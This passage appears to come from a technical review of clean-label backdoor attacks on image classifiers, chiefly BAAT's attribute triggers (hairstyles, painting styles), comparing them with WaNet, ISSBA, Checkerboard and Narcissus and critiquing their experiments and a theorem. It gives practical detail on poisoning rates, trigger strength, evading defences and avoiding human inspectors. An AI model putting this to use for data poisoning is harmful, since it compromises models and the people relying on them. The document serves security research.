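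Checkerboard is less efficient on larger images and on non-convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are convolutional). On the 100-class ImageNet selection, Yang and colleagues poisoned 40% of the target class and used a stronger pattern to reach 83.76%. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave only 35.77% against a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, and 100 gave 53.58%.

Neural Cleanse did not detect the fine pattern, but strong blurring or JPEG compression at quality 85 brought the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 1%. An attacker who expects this can use 2×2-pixel squares, which survive much better, but this requires poisoning more images.

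## Why triggers that differ from image to image are harder to learn

Nearly all the clean-label attacks described so far put the same pattern on every poisoned image. By 2021, researchers had built sample-specific backdoors, whose pixel changes differ from image to image, but these attacks relied on wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues tried clean-label versions of two well-known sample-specific attacks, WaNet and ISSBA, by putting the triggers only on images of the target class, but both failed.

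### Three ways to make a trigger depend on the image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network, a trigger generator $g$, alongside the classifier. The generator takes an image and returns a pattern to paint over part of it. During training, 10% of the images carried their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% carried a trigger generated for a different image and kept their correct label, so the classifier had to learn to ignore borrowed triggers. A further loss term,

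$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|},$$

grows when the generator gives similar patterns to two different images $x$ and $x'$. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.32%, and the classifier still gave the correct answer for 88.16% of the images with a borrowed trigger.

When Nguyen and Tran removed the loss term that penalised similar triggers, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give two different answers to the same kind of input, and its accuracy stayed at 10%. When they also removed the triggers borrowed from other images, training succeeded but produced an ordinary BadNets backdoor. The triggers varied only because of the penalty, and an attacker who only supplies data can't impose it, so this attack needs control of the training.

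WaNet bends the image slightly and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, start with a coarse grid of $k \times k$ control points and give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift between −1 and 1. If $R$ is the list of shifts and $\overline{|R|}$ their average size, the warping field is

$$M = \text{clip}\Big(\text{upsample}\Big(s \cdot \frac{R}{\overline{|R|}}\Big)\Big).$$

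Here $s$ is the strength of the warp, "upsample" smoothly extends the shifts from the grid to every pixel, and "clip" keeps the field from reaching outside the picture. The attacker uses the same field for every image, but the pixel changes differ between images because a small sideways shift barely changes a clear sky but changes the edge of a road sign a lot.

With $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%. Nguyen and Tran also explained the attack to forty people and asked them to judge whether pictures of traffic signs were genuine. They missed 38.6% of the warped pictures, compared with at most 8.7% for each of the four older triggers in the same test.

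WaNet's training also includes a "noise mode", in which 20% of the images have a randomly altered warp and keep their correct labels. Without it, the attack succeeded just as often, but the network learned pixel-level traces of warping instead of the particular warp, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor.

ISSBA uses steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. Li and colleagues jointly train an encoder to hide a short string in an image with as little visible change as possible and a decoder to read the string back. The attacker then uses the encoder to hide the same string, such as the name of the target class, in every poisoned image, but the faint noise that carries it depends on the image. The attack also changes the labels of the poisoned images. Its success rate was 99.5% with 10% of a 200-class ImageNet set poisoned, and more than 95% with 2% poisoned.

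Li and colleagues also added the trigger noise computed for one image to another. This lowered the success rate to 23.3% on ImageNet, but it was still 98.1% on photographs of faces, perhaps because the aligned faces resemble one another. The face triggers meet the formal definition of sample-specific, since no two are identical, but in practice they work much like a fixed trigger.

### The assumption that these attacks break

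Many earlier defences assume that a trigger taken from one image will also work on another. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a single pattern that works on every image. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes. This works when the trigger survives the mixing and dominates the rest of the picture, but a trigger matched to one image stops working when the content changes.

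Li and colleagues argue that defences based on removing neurons also depend on the same assumption, though less directly. A network may need only a few separate neurons to recognise a simple fixed pattern, so a defender can remove them without much damage. A trigger that differs in every image is more complicated and may not be confined to a few neurons. WaNet also breaks the narrower assumption that the trigger is a patch somewhere in the picture.

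### The same attacks with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues built clean-label versions of WaNet and ISSBA by poisoning 400 images, 80% of one class in their 100-class ImageNet set. They used WaNet without its noise mode. For comparison, they ran the ordinary versions, which change the labels, with the same number of poisoned images. They repeated all of this on their dataset of faces from 20 people. The table gives attack success rates.

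| Images and network | WaNet, labels changed | WaNet, labels correct | ISSBA, labels changed | ISSBA, labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 76.42% | 2.16% | 1.46% | 0.90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 40.82% | 0.96% | 1.78% | 0.90% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 71.90% | 14.45% | 9.15% | 4.70% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 29.25% | 9.90% | 8.75% | 4.15% |

On ImageNet, the clean-label versions succeeded between 0.90% and 2.16% of the time, and these figures probably overstate their effect. The test set has 5,000 images, 50 of them from the target class. A rate of 0.90% is exactly 45 out of 5,000, but no whole number out of the 4,950 images from other classes rounds to 0.90%. The rates therefore seem to include the target class's own images, most of which a model with no backdoor would also assign to that class. Those images alone would give a rate of just under 1% on ImageNet and about 4%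 on the faces, so the clean-label version of ISSBA seems to have had almost no effect on either set. The clean-label version of WaNet did have some effect on the faces.

The two attacks seem to fail for different reasons. For WaNet on ImageNet, restoring the correct labels reduced the success rate from 76.42% to 2.16% with VGG-16, as one would expect if the warp has to compete with ground-truth features. Such competition can't explain why ISSBA failed on ImageNet even with changed labels, because the picture then gives the network no help in predicting the target class. A more likely explanation is that 400 examples were too few for the network to learn the hidden string, since Li and colleagues had used between 2,000 and 10,000. Their images were also larger (224 by 224 pixels, compared with 128 by 128).

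### Fixed versions of the same triggers

Zhu and colleagues directly tested whether variation makes a trigger harder to learn by removing the variation and leaving everything else alone. They took an image poisoned by ISSBA, subtracted the original image, and added the difference, as a fixed pattern, to every image they poisoned. They did this with three randomly chosen images to get three fixed versions of ISSBA, and made three fixed versions of WaNet in the same way. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet set at several poisoning rates.

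The fixed version of each trigger had a higher success rate than the sample-specific original at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1% of the training set. With 100 equal classes, a clean-label attacker can poison at most 1% of the set, so at least the higher rates must have involved changed labels. The experiment therefore shows that variation makes a trigger harder to learn even when ground-truth features don't compete with it.

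This comparison isolates the effect of variability better for ISSBA than for WaNet. Both versions of ISSBA add noise, and they differ only in whether the noise varies from image to image. A fixed version of WaNet replaces the warp with a faint outline of one particular picture laid over all the others, so the kind of trigger changes along with its variability.

Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap. The natural features in the poisoned images already support the label, and they vary from one image to the next. The attacker can make only the trigger identical in all of them, and an identical trigger gives the network a consistent signal to link to the label.

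But a fixed pattern is not enough by itself. In the ImageNet test where their checkerboard reached 83.76%, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 0.13%, SIG 0.11% and Narcissus 10.25%. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK* that small details can matter even when the trigger is a plain square and the attacker changes the labels. At a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the success rate against a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%.

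### A theorem about a simplified model

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, their Theorem 1. According to the theory of the "neural tangent kernel", a very wide neural network behaves roughly like kernel regression, a method that classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. The theorem replaces the network with kernel regression and measures similarity with the RBF (radial basis function) kernel,

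$$K(a, b) = e^{-\eta \|a - b\|^2},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The similarity is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The theorem assumes that the images are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, that the clean ones are evenly divided among the classes, and that both attacks poison the same images. It also assumes that the triggers are additive, so a poisoned training image is $x_i + t$ in the fixed attack and $x_i + t_i$ in the sample-specific one. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the model's expected confidence in the target class on a triggered test image is at least as high for the fixed attack as for the sample-specific one.

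The proof considers a test image $x$ with the trigger $t$. Let $A$ be the sum of its similarities to the clean training images of the target class, $B$ the sum for all clean training images, and $P$ the sum for the poisoned ones. The model's confidence in the target class is the share of the total similarity that comes from images with the target label:

$$c = \frac{A + P}{B + P}.$$

The clean images are the same in both attacks, so $A$ and $B$ are too, and only $P$ differs. Subtracting one confidence from the other gives

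$$c_{\text{fixed}} - c_{\text{specific}} = \frac{(B - A)\,(P_{\text{fixed}} - P_{\text{specific}})}{(B + P_{\text{fixed}})(B + P_{\text{specific}})}.$$

$B$ is larger than $A$ because it also includes the other classes. The sign of the result therefore depends only on whether the triggered test image is more similar to the fixed attack's poisoned images or to the sample-specific attack's.

In the fixed attack, the test image and the poisoned training image contain the same trigger, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other: $(x + t) - (x_i + t) = x - x_i$. In the sample-specific attack, a difference between triggers remains. Write $\Delta x_i = x - x_i$ for the difference between the images and $\Delta t_i = t - t_i$ for the difference between the triggers. The squared distance is then

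$$\|\Delta x_i + \Delta t_i\|^2 = \|\Delta x_i\|^2 + \|\Delta t_i\|^2 + 2\,\Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i .$$

Putting both distances into the kernel and summing over the poisoned images gives

$$P_{\text{fixed}} - P_{\text{specific}} = \sum_i K(x, x_i)\Big(1 - e^{-\eta\|\Delta t_i\|^2}\, e^{-2\eta\, \Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i}\Big).$$

If the inner product $\Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i$ is zero, the last factor is 1, and a sample-specific poison contributes only $e^{-\eta\|\Delta t_i\|^2}$ times as much as a fixed one. If $\eta\|\Delta t_i\|^2$ is 1, for example, it contributes 37% as much. The intuition behind the theorem is that the differences between triggers push the poisoned images further from the test image, so each has less influence on the prediction.

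To finish the proof, Zhu and colleagues drop the factor $e^{-\eta\|\Delta t_i\|^2}$. This is legitimate, since the factor is at most 1 and removing it can only make the expression smaller:

$$P_{\text{fixed}} - P_{\text{specific}} \;\ge\; \sum_i K(x, x_i)\Big(1 - e^{-2\eta\, \Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i}\Big) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

### The last inequality does not always hold

The final "$\ge 0$" is guaranteed only if the inner products $\Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i$ are non-negative, which the assumptions don't ensure. For example, suppose each image has a single pixel. Let the test image be $x = 1$ with trigger $t = 1$, and let the only poisoned training image be $x_i = 0$ with trigger $t_i = 2$. The image difference is 1 and the trigger difference is −1, so the inner product is −1.

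The triggered test image has the value $1 + 1 = 2$, and so does the sample-specific poison, $0 + 2 = 2$, so their similarity is 1. In the fixed attack, the poisoned image is $0 + 1 = 1$, and its similarity to the test image is only $e^{-\eta}$. The model is therefore more confident on this test image under the sample-specific attack, the opposite of the proof's conclusion. The difference $P_{\text{fixed}} - P_{\text{specific}}$ is itself negative, so the problem is more than a loose bound.

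Such cases are probably uncommon for real images. If we keep the factor that the proof drops, each term is non-negative whenever

$$\|\Delta t_i\|^2 + 2\,\Delta t_i^{\top} \Delta x_i \ge 0 .$$

This is a weaker requirement than a non-negative inner product. If the triggers are random noise spread over thousands of pixels, the positive and negative terms of the inner product largely cancel, while the terms of the squared length are never negative and so cannot cancel. The condition will then usually hold unless the noise is extremely faint.

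The comparison of similarities can also be rescued on average. Suppose that the test image and the poisoned images are independent draws from the same distribution and that the triggers are independent of all of them. An RBF similarity can always be written as an inner product of two feature vectors, $K(a, b) = \psi(a)^{\top}\psi(b)$. Let $m_t$ be the average of $\psi(x + t)$ over all images. The kernel depends only on the difference between two images, so adding the same trigger to all of them doesn't change the length of this average vector. All the vectors $m_t$ therefore have the same length, and the inner product of two vectors of equal length is at most that length squared:

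$$\mathbb{E}\,K(x + t,\, x_i + t_i) = m_t^{\top} m_{t_i} \;\le\; \|m_t\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,K(x + t,\, x_i + t).$$

On average, then, a triggered test image is at least as similar to the fixed attack's poisons as to the sample-specific ones. For the average confidence to be at least as high under the fixed attack too, the other quantities in the formula for $c_{\text{fixed}} - c_{\text{specific}}$ must not vary too much between test images.

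The averaging argument fits attacks that change labels better than clean-label attacks. A clean-label attacker poisons only images of the target class but later uses the trigger on images of other classes, so the two groups come from different distributions. The triggers also depend on the images, since ISSBA's encoder computes its noise from each image and the effect of a warp varies with the image's content.

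The choice of kernel is another weak point, because the proof uses the RBF kernel, while the theory of wide networks leads to the neural tangent kernel. Kernels may well differ in how vulnerable they are to backdoors. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) compares the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, another standard choice, to investigate why the former is so vulnerable. Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only which attack does better and can't predict a gap of 30 points. The experiment with fixed versions is much stronger evidence that variation makes a trigger harder to learn.

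### Making the trigger stronger

An attacker could strengthen a trigger that is too faint for the model to learn. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the clean-label attacks, using a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet set. They raised the strength $s$ for WaNet and multiplied the added noise by a constant factor for ISSBA.

| WaNet strength | Attack success rate | ISSBA factor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
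| 0 | 0.96% | 0 | 0.90% |
| 0.5 | 1.44% | 2 | 0.94% |
| 1 | 13.98% | 4 | 0.92% |
| 1.5 | 40.50% | 6 | 1.10% |
| 2 | 60.02% | 8 | 1.48% |

The results in the first row can't be for a warp of strength zero, and seem to be the default results entered there by mistake. A warp of strength zero leaves the image unchanged, so the model should be no different from one trained on clean data, and a clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 79.82%. But the row's success rates and benign accuracies (79.58% and 77.60%) are identical to those of the main test at the default settings. This makes little difference to the trend in the other rows.

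Strengthening the trigger did not help ISSBA, whose success rate stayed below 1.5% even with eight times the noise. Images already in the target class probably account for much of that. WaNet's success rate, however, rose from about 1% to 60.02%, roughly what BAAT achieves with the same network and images, and its benign accuracy hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues call the effect of greater strength mild for both attacks, but this is hard to accept for WaNet. A network can evidently learn a sample-specific trigger from correctly labelled images if the trigger is strong enough.

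The argument against a stronger warp therefore depends on how the images look. Zhu and colleagues show examples with blurring and ringing (false ripples near edges) and judge that a human inspector would find them suspicious. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on people. Nguyen and Tran's inspection test used much fainter warps, and they describe warps as almost invisible only when the strength is below 0.75 and the grid has fewer than six points per side. Zhu and colleagues set what they call the kernel size to 32. If this refers to the grid, some of the visible damage may come from the fine grid, and a smoother warp of the same strength might look more natural.

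Besides changing the trigger's strength, an attacker can also choose which images to poison. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues tested the attack that reduces the number of shades of blue. It changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original value, so its changes also differ from image to image. With correct labels, the attack failed on randomly chosen images but worked well on images that were already hard to classify. Choosing hard images would help less in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which poisoned most of the class anyway.

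Another option is to train a network to produce the varying marks. *X-Mark* (2026) does this for medical images, placing a different mark in the most salient regions of each image and leaving the labels correct. The marks are meant to protect the dataset's owner, who can later check whether a suspicious model misclassifies marked images, which would suggest that somebody trained it on the owner's data.

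Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem with stronger triggers to warps and hidden strings being unrelated to what the picture shows. People and networks both treat them as noise, so strengthening them soon spoils the picture. BAAT instead changes something that belongs in the picture, such as a person's hair, where even a large change can look natural.

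## How BAAT turns an attribute into a trigger, and how often it works

Turning a person's hair purple changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, yet a viewer may just see a photograph of somebody with purple hair. Anyone would notice the same amount of change if it were spread over the picture as noise.

Zhu and colleagues don't formally define an attribute, because they think too little is known about human vision to do so. They advise picking a distinctive attribute and giving it a value that is rare but not abnormal. They tested a hairstyle as the trigger for a face-recognition model and a painting style as the trigger for a model that classifies everyday images.

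### From an edited photograph to a backdoor

The attack on faces uses HairCLIP, an existing program that changes the hair in a photograph to match a text description or a reference picture. The attacker settles on one value, a purple "hi-top" (tall on top and short at the sides), and keeps it throughout. If $a$ stands for that choice and $G_a$ for the editor, the poisoned version of a photograph $x$ is

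$$x' = G_a(x).$$

Suppose the target class is a man called Tom. The attacker picks 320 of Tom's 400 training photographs at random, runs them through HairCLIP and replaces the originals with the results, still labelled "Tom". Tom's other 80 photographs and all the photographs of the other 19 people stay as they were.

The victim then trains a classifier in the usual way. It learns what Tom normally looks like from the 80 unedited photographs. The 320 edited ones also show Tom's face, but with purple hi-top hair, which appears in nobody else's photographs. The model can therefore reduce its loss by linking that hairstyle to the label "Tom".

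To use the backdoor, the attacker edits a photograph of somebody else, say Tina, using the same program to give her the same hair. If the attack works, the model classifies the picture as Tom. It still recognises Tina in unedited photographs.

Everyday images have no single part like hair that the attacker could change in all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the style of the whole picture. ArtFlow, a style-transfer program, takes a photograph $x$ and a style image $s$ and redraws the photograph in the manner of the style image:

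$$x' = T(x, s).$$

The attacker chooses an oil painting as $s$, repaints 400 of the 500 training images of the target class, and later repaints any other image they want the model to misclassify.

Zhu and colleagues measured an average editing time of 56.7 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so 400 images would take about 23 seconds. This excludes training the editor, which someone else has already done. The attacker also needs no surrogate model, so the attack can't be weakened by a mismatch between surrogate and victim.

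### Why the attribute value has to be rare

The attack would probably fail with brown hair. Zhu and colleagues explain that pictures with the chosen value but a different label work against the backdoor, because they teach the model that the value doesn't indicate the target class. A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. If $m$ is the number of edited photographs of Tom, $M$ the number of photographs of other people, and $r$ the share of those that have the attribute naturally, then the share of pictures with the attribute that carry the label "Tom" is roughly

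$$\frac{m}{m + rM}.$$

Here $m$ is 320 and $M$ is 7,600. If no other photograph shows a purple hi-top, the share is 100%, and the hair predicts the label perfectly. If 1% of the other photographs showed one, the share would be 81%. If the trigger were instead a hair colour found in 40% of the other photographs, the share would be under 10%, and the model would gain little by relying on it.

A common value would also expose the attack. If the model did learn to treat brown hair as a sign of Tom, it would misclassify many ordinary photographs, and benign accuracy would drop.

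Zhu and colleagues state the rule but don't test it, because every attribute value they tried was rare. Their experiments therefore don't establish their claim that BAAT works well with arbitrary triggers.

### What the network may have learned

ArtFlow's brush strokes follow the contours of each photograph, so BAAT's pixel changes are sample-specific with painting styles as well as with hair. By the theorem in the previous section, this variation should make the trigger hard to learn. But the theorem compares images pixel by pixel, whereas a neural network first turns pixels into features. Purple hair on two people may produce similar features even though few pixels match.

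If so, BAAT avoids the difficulty instead of overcoming it. Its trigger varies in the pixels, where a defence might look for a shared pattern, but is close to fixed in the features of a network that has learned to recognise hair colour. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how similar these features are. They built fixed versions of WaNet and ISSBA but not of BAAT, so how much the variation weakens the attack remains unknown.

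An editing program can also leave faint traces in every picture it produces, and the network may have learned these instead of the attribute. All the edited training photographs show Tom, so the traces would predict his label as reliably as the hair does. Something similar happened earlier with WaNet, where the network learned pixel-level traces of warping unless the training discouraged it.

Two simple tests would help settle whether the model responds to the hair itself or to traces of the editor. One is to use HairCLIP to give other people ordinary brown hair and check whether the model still classifies them as Tom. The other is to show the model unedited photographs of people with a purple hi-top. Zhu and colleagues report neither test. If the model responds to the hair, dye or a wig might fool it, but if it responds to traces of the editor, only an edited file could.

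### Success rates on faces and everyday images

The face experiments use photographs from VGGFace2, a large collection of pictures of public figures, and the other experiments use a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues trained the face models from scratch, but for ImageNet they started from networks already trained on all of ImageNet. The only data augmentation was random left-to-right flipping.

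They compared BAAT with the label-consistent attack, TUAP, and both versions of WaNet and ISSBA. Every attack poisoned the same number of images. Each cell in the table gives benign accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Attack | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.20% / not given | 78.60% / not given | 86.04% / not given | 79.82% / not given |
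| WaNet, labels changed | 79.30% / 71.90% | 73.95% / 29.25% | 85.44% / 76.42% | 79.42% / 40.82% |
| ISSBA, labels changed | 75.85% / 9.15% | 71.05% / 8.75% | 85.04% / 1.46% | 77.74% / 1.78% |
| WaNet, labels correct | 79.60% / 14.45% | 75.85% / 9.90% | 85.32% / 2.16% | 79.58% / 0.96% |
| ISSBA, labels correct | 77.05% / 4.70% | 73.45% / 4.15% | 85.20% / 0.90% | 77.60% / 0.90% |
| Label-consistent | 80.00% / 4.55% | 77.75% / 4.55% | 86.08% / 0.72% | 79.74% / 0.82% |
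| TUAP | 79.50% / 46.40% | 76.25% / 55.90% | 86.22% / 16.28% | 79.38% / 19.06% |
| BAAT | 79.65% / 78.15% | 77.15% / 80.60% | 87.40% / 66.44% | 82.46% / 59.28% |

BAAT had the highest success rate of any clean-label attack in all four tests. It beat TUAP, the runner-up, by 25 to 32 percentage points on faces and by 40 to 50 on ImageNet. It also beat WaNet with changed labels in every test except VGG-16 on ImageNet.

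The success rates for BAAT and the weaker attacks seem to include test images that already belong to the target class. Leaving these out would lower BAAT's rates only slightly, by at most about 1.2 points on faces and 0.4 points on ImageNet.

### An unexplained gain in accuracy

On faces, BAAT lowered benign accuracy by 0.55 points with VGG-16 and 1.45 with ResNet-18. On ImageNet, it raised benign accuracy by 1.36 and 2.64 points respectively. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the repainted images acted as data augmentation and helped the model generalise, but leave the question for future work.

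Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the results. With ResNet-18, a gain of 2.64 points means the model classified 132 more test images correctly. Only 50 test images belong to the target class, so most of the gain must come from the other 99 classes, whose training images the attacker did not alter. Zhu and colleagues also found that benign accuracy falls slowly as the attacker poisons more images, whereas one would expect it to rise if repainting helped.

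With other painting styles and other target classes, accuracy stayed between 82.26% and 82.56%, while the unattacked model and all the other attacks on this network were below 80%, so a fluke in one training run doesn't explain the gain either. More likely, the BAAT models had a slightly different set-up from the rest. If so, we can't use the comparison with the unattacked model to judge whether the attack reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

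### Other attributes, target classes and poisoning rates

Zhu and colleagues varied the attack in three ways, using ResNet-18 each time. For faces, they combined two hairstyles with two colours:

| Hair | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Purple hi-top | 77.15% | 80.60% |
| Green hi-top | 76.90% | 86.60% |
| Purple, curly | 77.00% | 74.05% |
| Green, curly | 76.90% | 81.55% |

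Green did better than purple with both cuts, by 6 and 7.5 points, and the hi-top did better than the curly style in both colours. Random variation among the 2,000 test photographs would account for only a point or two. But Zhu and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. They also did not test changing only the colour or only the cut, which would have shown how much each contributes.

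On ImageNet, the attack's success rate ranged from 55.76% to 64.26% across four painting styles. The target class made little difference, with rates from 57.70% to 59.34% across four classes. It mattered more on faces, where rates ranged from 78.10% to 88.80% across four target people. Some people may be easier to imitate because their ordinary photographs already look more like the edited ones, but nobody has checked this.

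BAAT's success rate rose with the number of poisoned images. In these experiments, the attacker had to edit most of the target class before BAAT passed 50% on both datasets. It did so at 60% of the class, which is 240 photographs of one person or 300 ImageNet pictures.

### How strong were the other attacks?

The label-consistent attack succeeded 4.55% of the time on faces and less than 1% of the time on ImageNet, no better than one would expect from a model with no backdoor. In an earlier test by Zhu and colleagues, also with 80% of the target class poisoned, the same attack succeeded 86.99% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attack therefore doesn't work with the settings used here, but better settings might have produced a working backdoor.

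One possible reason is that its adversarial perturbations could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In the experiment on ground-truth features described earlier, perturbations of that size lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only about four percentage points. When the real features remain that useful, training does little to make the model learn a small corner pattern.

TUAP worked better, though under an even tighter limit of 4 levels per pixel. BAAT had no such limit, so the experiment compares a large, visible change that fits the picture with small changes meant to be hard to see. That is a fair test of the idea behind BAAT, but it doesn't show that BAAT would beat a stronger TUAP trigger.

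The 2023 version of the BAAT paper does not compare BAAT with Narcissus, which had appeared in 2022 and was by then the obvious rival. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small pictures, Zeng and colleagues used Narcissus to alter 0.05% of the training data and reached a success rate of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks. These results show that Narcissus was a strong competitor, but the settings differ too much from BAAT's to show which attack is better.

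A plain trigger on target-class images would have been another useful comparison. Zeng and colleagues found that this approach fails on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker poisons an extreme share of the class, such as 70%. BAAT's main experiments exceed that share. A visible pattern across the whole picture might have worked at 80%, and testing one would have separated the benefit of using an attribute from that of poisoning so much of the class.

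### How many errors come from the edit itself?

Changing somebody's hair makes them harder to recognise, and an oil painting of a dog differs a good deal from the photographs that the model saw in training. Even a model with no backdoor will misclassify some edited images, and some of those errors will happen to fall on the target class. The useful measure of the attack is therefore

$$\text{effect} = \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned model}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{unpoisoned model}},$$

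with the same edited images shown to both models. Zhu and colleagues give no attack success rate for an unpoisoned model, so the second number is missing.

An unpoisoned model would probably put only a small share of the edited pictures in the target class. If its predictions for edited faces were spread evenly among the 20 people, 5% would end up there. For the 100 ImageNet classes, the figure would be 1%. But the errors may not be spread evenly, because the edited pictures have a lot in common. A model might assign many of them to the same class, such as the person whose real hair looks most like a purple hi-top.

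The tests with different target classes put a ceiling on this. If $b_k$ is the share of edited images that an unpoisoned model assigns to class $k$, then

$$b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 \le 100\%$$

for any four classes, because the model assigns each image to only one class. The average of the four shares is therefore at most 25%. BAAT's success rate on the same four classes averaged 83.0% on faces and 58.7% on ImageNet. Even in the worst case, then, poisoning accounts for at least 58 points of the average on faces and 33 on ImageNet.

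The worst case is very unlikely, since the unpoisoned model would have to place every edited picture in one of those four classes. The missing baseline therefore doesn't cast doubt on whether BAAT plants a backdoor, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain, particularly for a single target class and for the smaller differences between hairstyles or painting styles.

### Publication history and outside tests

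*BAAT*, a 2022 workshop paper, introduced the idea of using image attributes as triggers. Its abstract reports that older sample-specific attacks have little effect when labels are correct, and proposes attributes as the solution. A longer version by Zhu and colleagues, published in 2025 in the security journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, adds an analysis of why those attacks fail.

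Reproducing the results may take some effort. In November 2025, THUYimingLi's *BackdoorBox*, a public toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences, still listed BAAT among the methods under development, though it already had working versions of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues compared with BAAT. The toolbox's contributors include Yiming Li, one of BAAT's inventors.

Yang and colleagues provide the best outside evidence. In 2026 they ran BAAT on four datasets to compare it with Checkerboard, with five training runs per result. Their data differed from Zhu and colleagues', and they used far fewer poisoned images on three of the four datasets, so this is not an exact replication. The table also includes COMBAT, a 2024 clean-label attack that optimises a trigger generator. The last four columns give attack success rates against a ResNet-18.

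| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | BAAT | Narcissus | COMBAT | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 34.99% | 0.53% | 6.08% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 83.30% | 11.42% | 4.77% | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 37.01% | 8.29% | 36.45% | 100.00% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 40% | 93.40% | 10.25% | 57.68% | 83.76% |

The ImageNet result is the most favourable to BAAT, which beat every other attack there, including Checkerboard. Its success rate was much higher than the 59.28% that Zhu and colleagues measured for the same type of network, even though a smaller share of the target class was poisoned. The CIFAR-100 result shows that BAAT can succeed when a tenth of the class is poisoned, so an attacker may need much less control over the data than the original experiments suggested.

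The two groups' ImageNet tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues used larger pictures (224 by 224 pixels) and 1,300 training images per class instead of 500. They also seem to have trained their network from scratch. A network already trained on the full ImageNet collection recognises most pictures from the start, so it relies less on the trigger. The original experiments on faces fit this explanation, because those networks also started from scratch and the attack succeeded more often, but neither group tested it.

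The results with 20 poisoned images are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues tested an unpoisoned model only with Checkerboard's pattern, so the baseline for BAAT's edits is missing here too. The missing baseline matters most for CelebA-8, which sorts faces into eight classes by heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. The target class contains 28% of the training photographs, and an edit that disturbs the mouth or makeup could push faces into such a large class even without a backdoor. Even attacks that did almost nothing on ImageNet, such as the label-consistent attack and SIG, scored 6% to 7% on this dataset.

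The outside tests also did not reproduce the gain in benign accuracy. BAAT lowered it from 70.34% to 69.02% on ImageNet and hardly changed it on the other three datasets. This fits the suspicion that the gain in the original experiments came from a difference in set-up.

Yang and colleagues list BAAT separately from most other attacks in their results because it doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. They note that its poisoned ImageNet images look much less like the originals than Checkerboard's do. BAAT changes images visibly by design, so its stealth depends on whether people accept the edited image as genuine.

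### Would an inspector notice?

Zhu and colleagues show examples of their poisoned images and consider them stealthy, but they report no test with human inspectors. Zeng and colleagues had professional annotators check poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but none of those images used attribute triggers.

The argument that the trigger is stealthy on faces assumes that whoever uses the dataset doesn't know what the target person looks like. An inspector who has never seen Tom can't tell from a single photograph that his hair isn't purple. But the inspector can learn what Tom looks like from the dataset, where 320 of his 400 photographs show him with the same unusual hair and 80 show him without it.

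If an inspector opens five of Tom's photographs at random, the chance that at least two have been edited is over 99%, and the chance of seeing both kinds of hair is about two in three. With ten photographs, the chance of seeing both kinds rises to about nine in ten. People dye their hair, so seeing both kinds doesn't prove tampering. But an inspector might find it strange that the same cut and colour appear in so many photographs, especially if they were taken at different ages or on different occasions.

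A random sample of the whole dataset reveals much less. Among 100 photographs from the full face set, about four would show the purple hi-top, all labelled as Tom, and the inspector might well take it for his usual look. BAAT's stealth therefore depends on whether the victim looks at images one at a time or class by class. A program that counts attributes in each class would not need any information about Tom either.

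Zhu and colleagues assume that users accept any everyday image whose content matches its label, which they consider realistic for large and complicated datasets. An oil painting of a dog does show a dog, and a dataset gathered from the web may contain some art. But in the main experiment, the attacker repaints 80% of the images in one class in the same oil-painting style and none in the other 99 classes. Anyone who opened a page of thumbnails for that class would notice the style immediately, but a random sample of 100 images from the whole dataset would contain fewer than one repainted image on average.

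The attacker can reduce this risk by editing fewer images. The CIFAR-100 result is encouraging for the attacker, because a hairstyle or painting style in 10% of a class is far easier to overlook than one in 80%. On faces, however, the high success rates so far come from editing most of the target person's photographs, and nobody has shown that BAAT can reliably fool a face-recognition model without doing so.

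The source of the data also affects how suspicious the pictures look. Zeng and colleagues point out that developers often build face-recognition datasets from photographs that different users supply. A user who wants to plant a backdoor under their own name controls the whole class and could really wear the hairstyle, which would make the photographs genuine as well as correctly labelled. The experiments also leave open whether such photographs would plant a backdoor as well as edited ones do.

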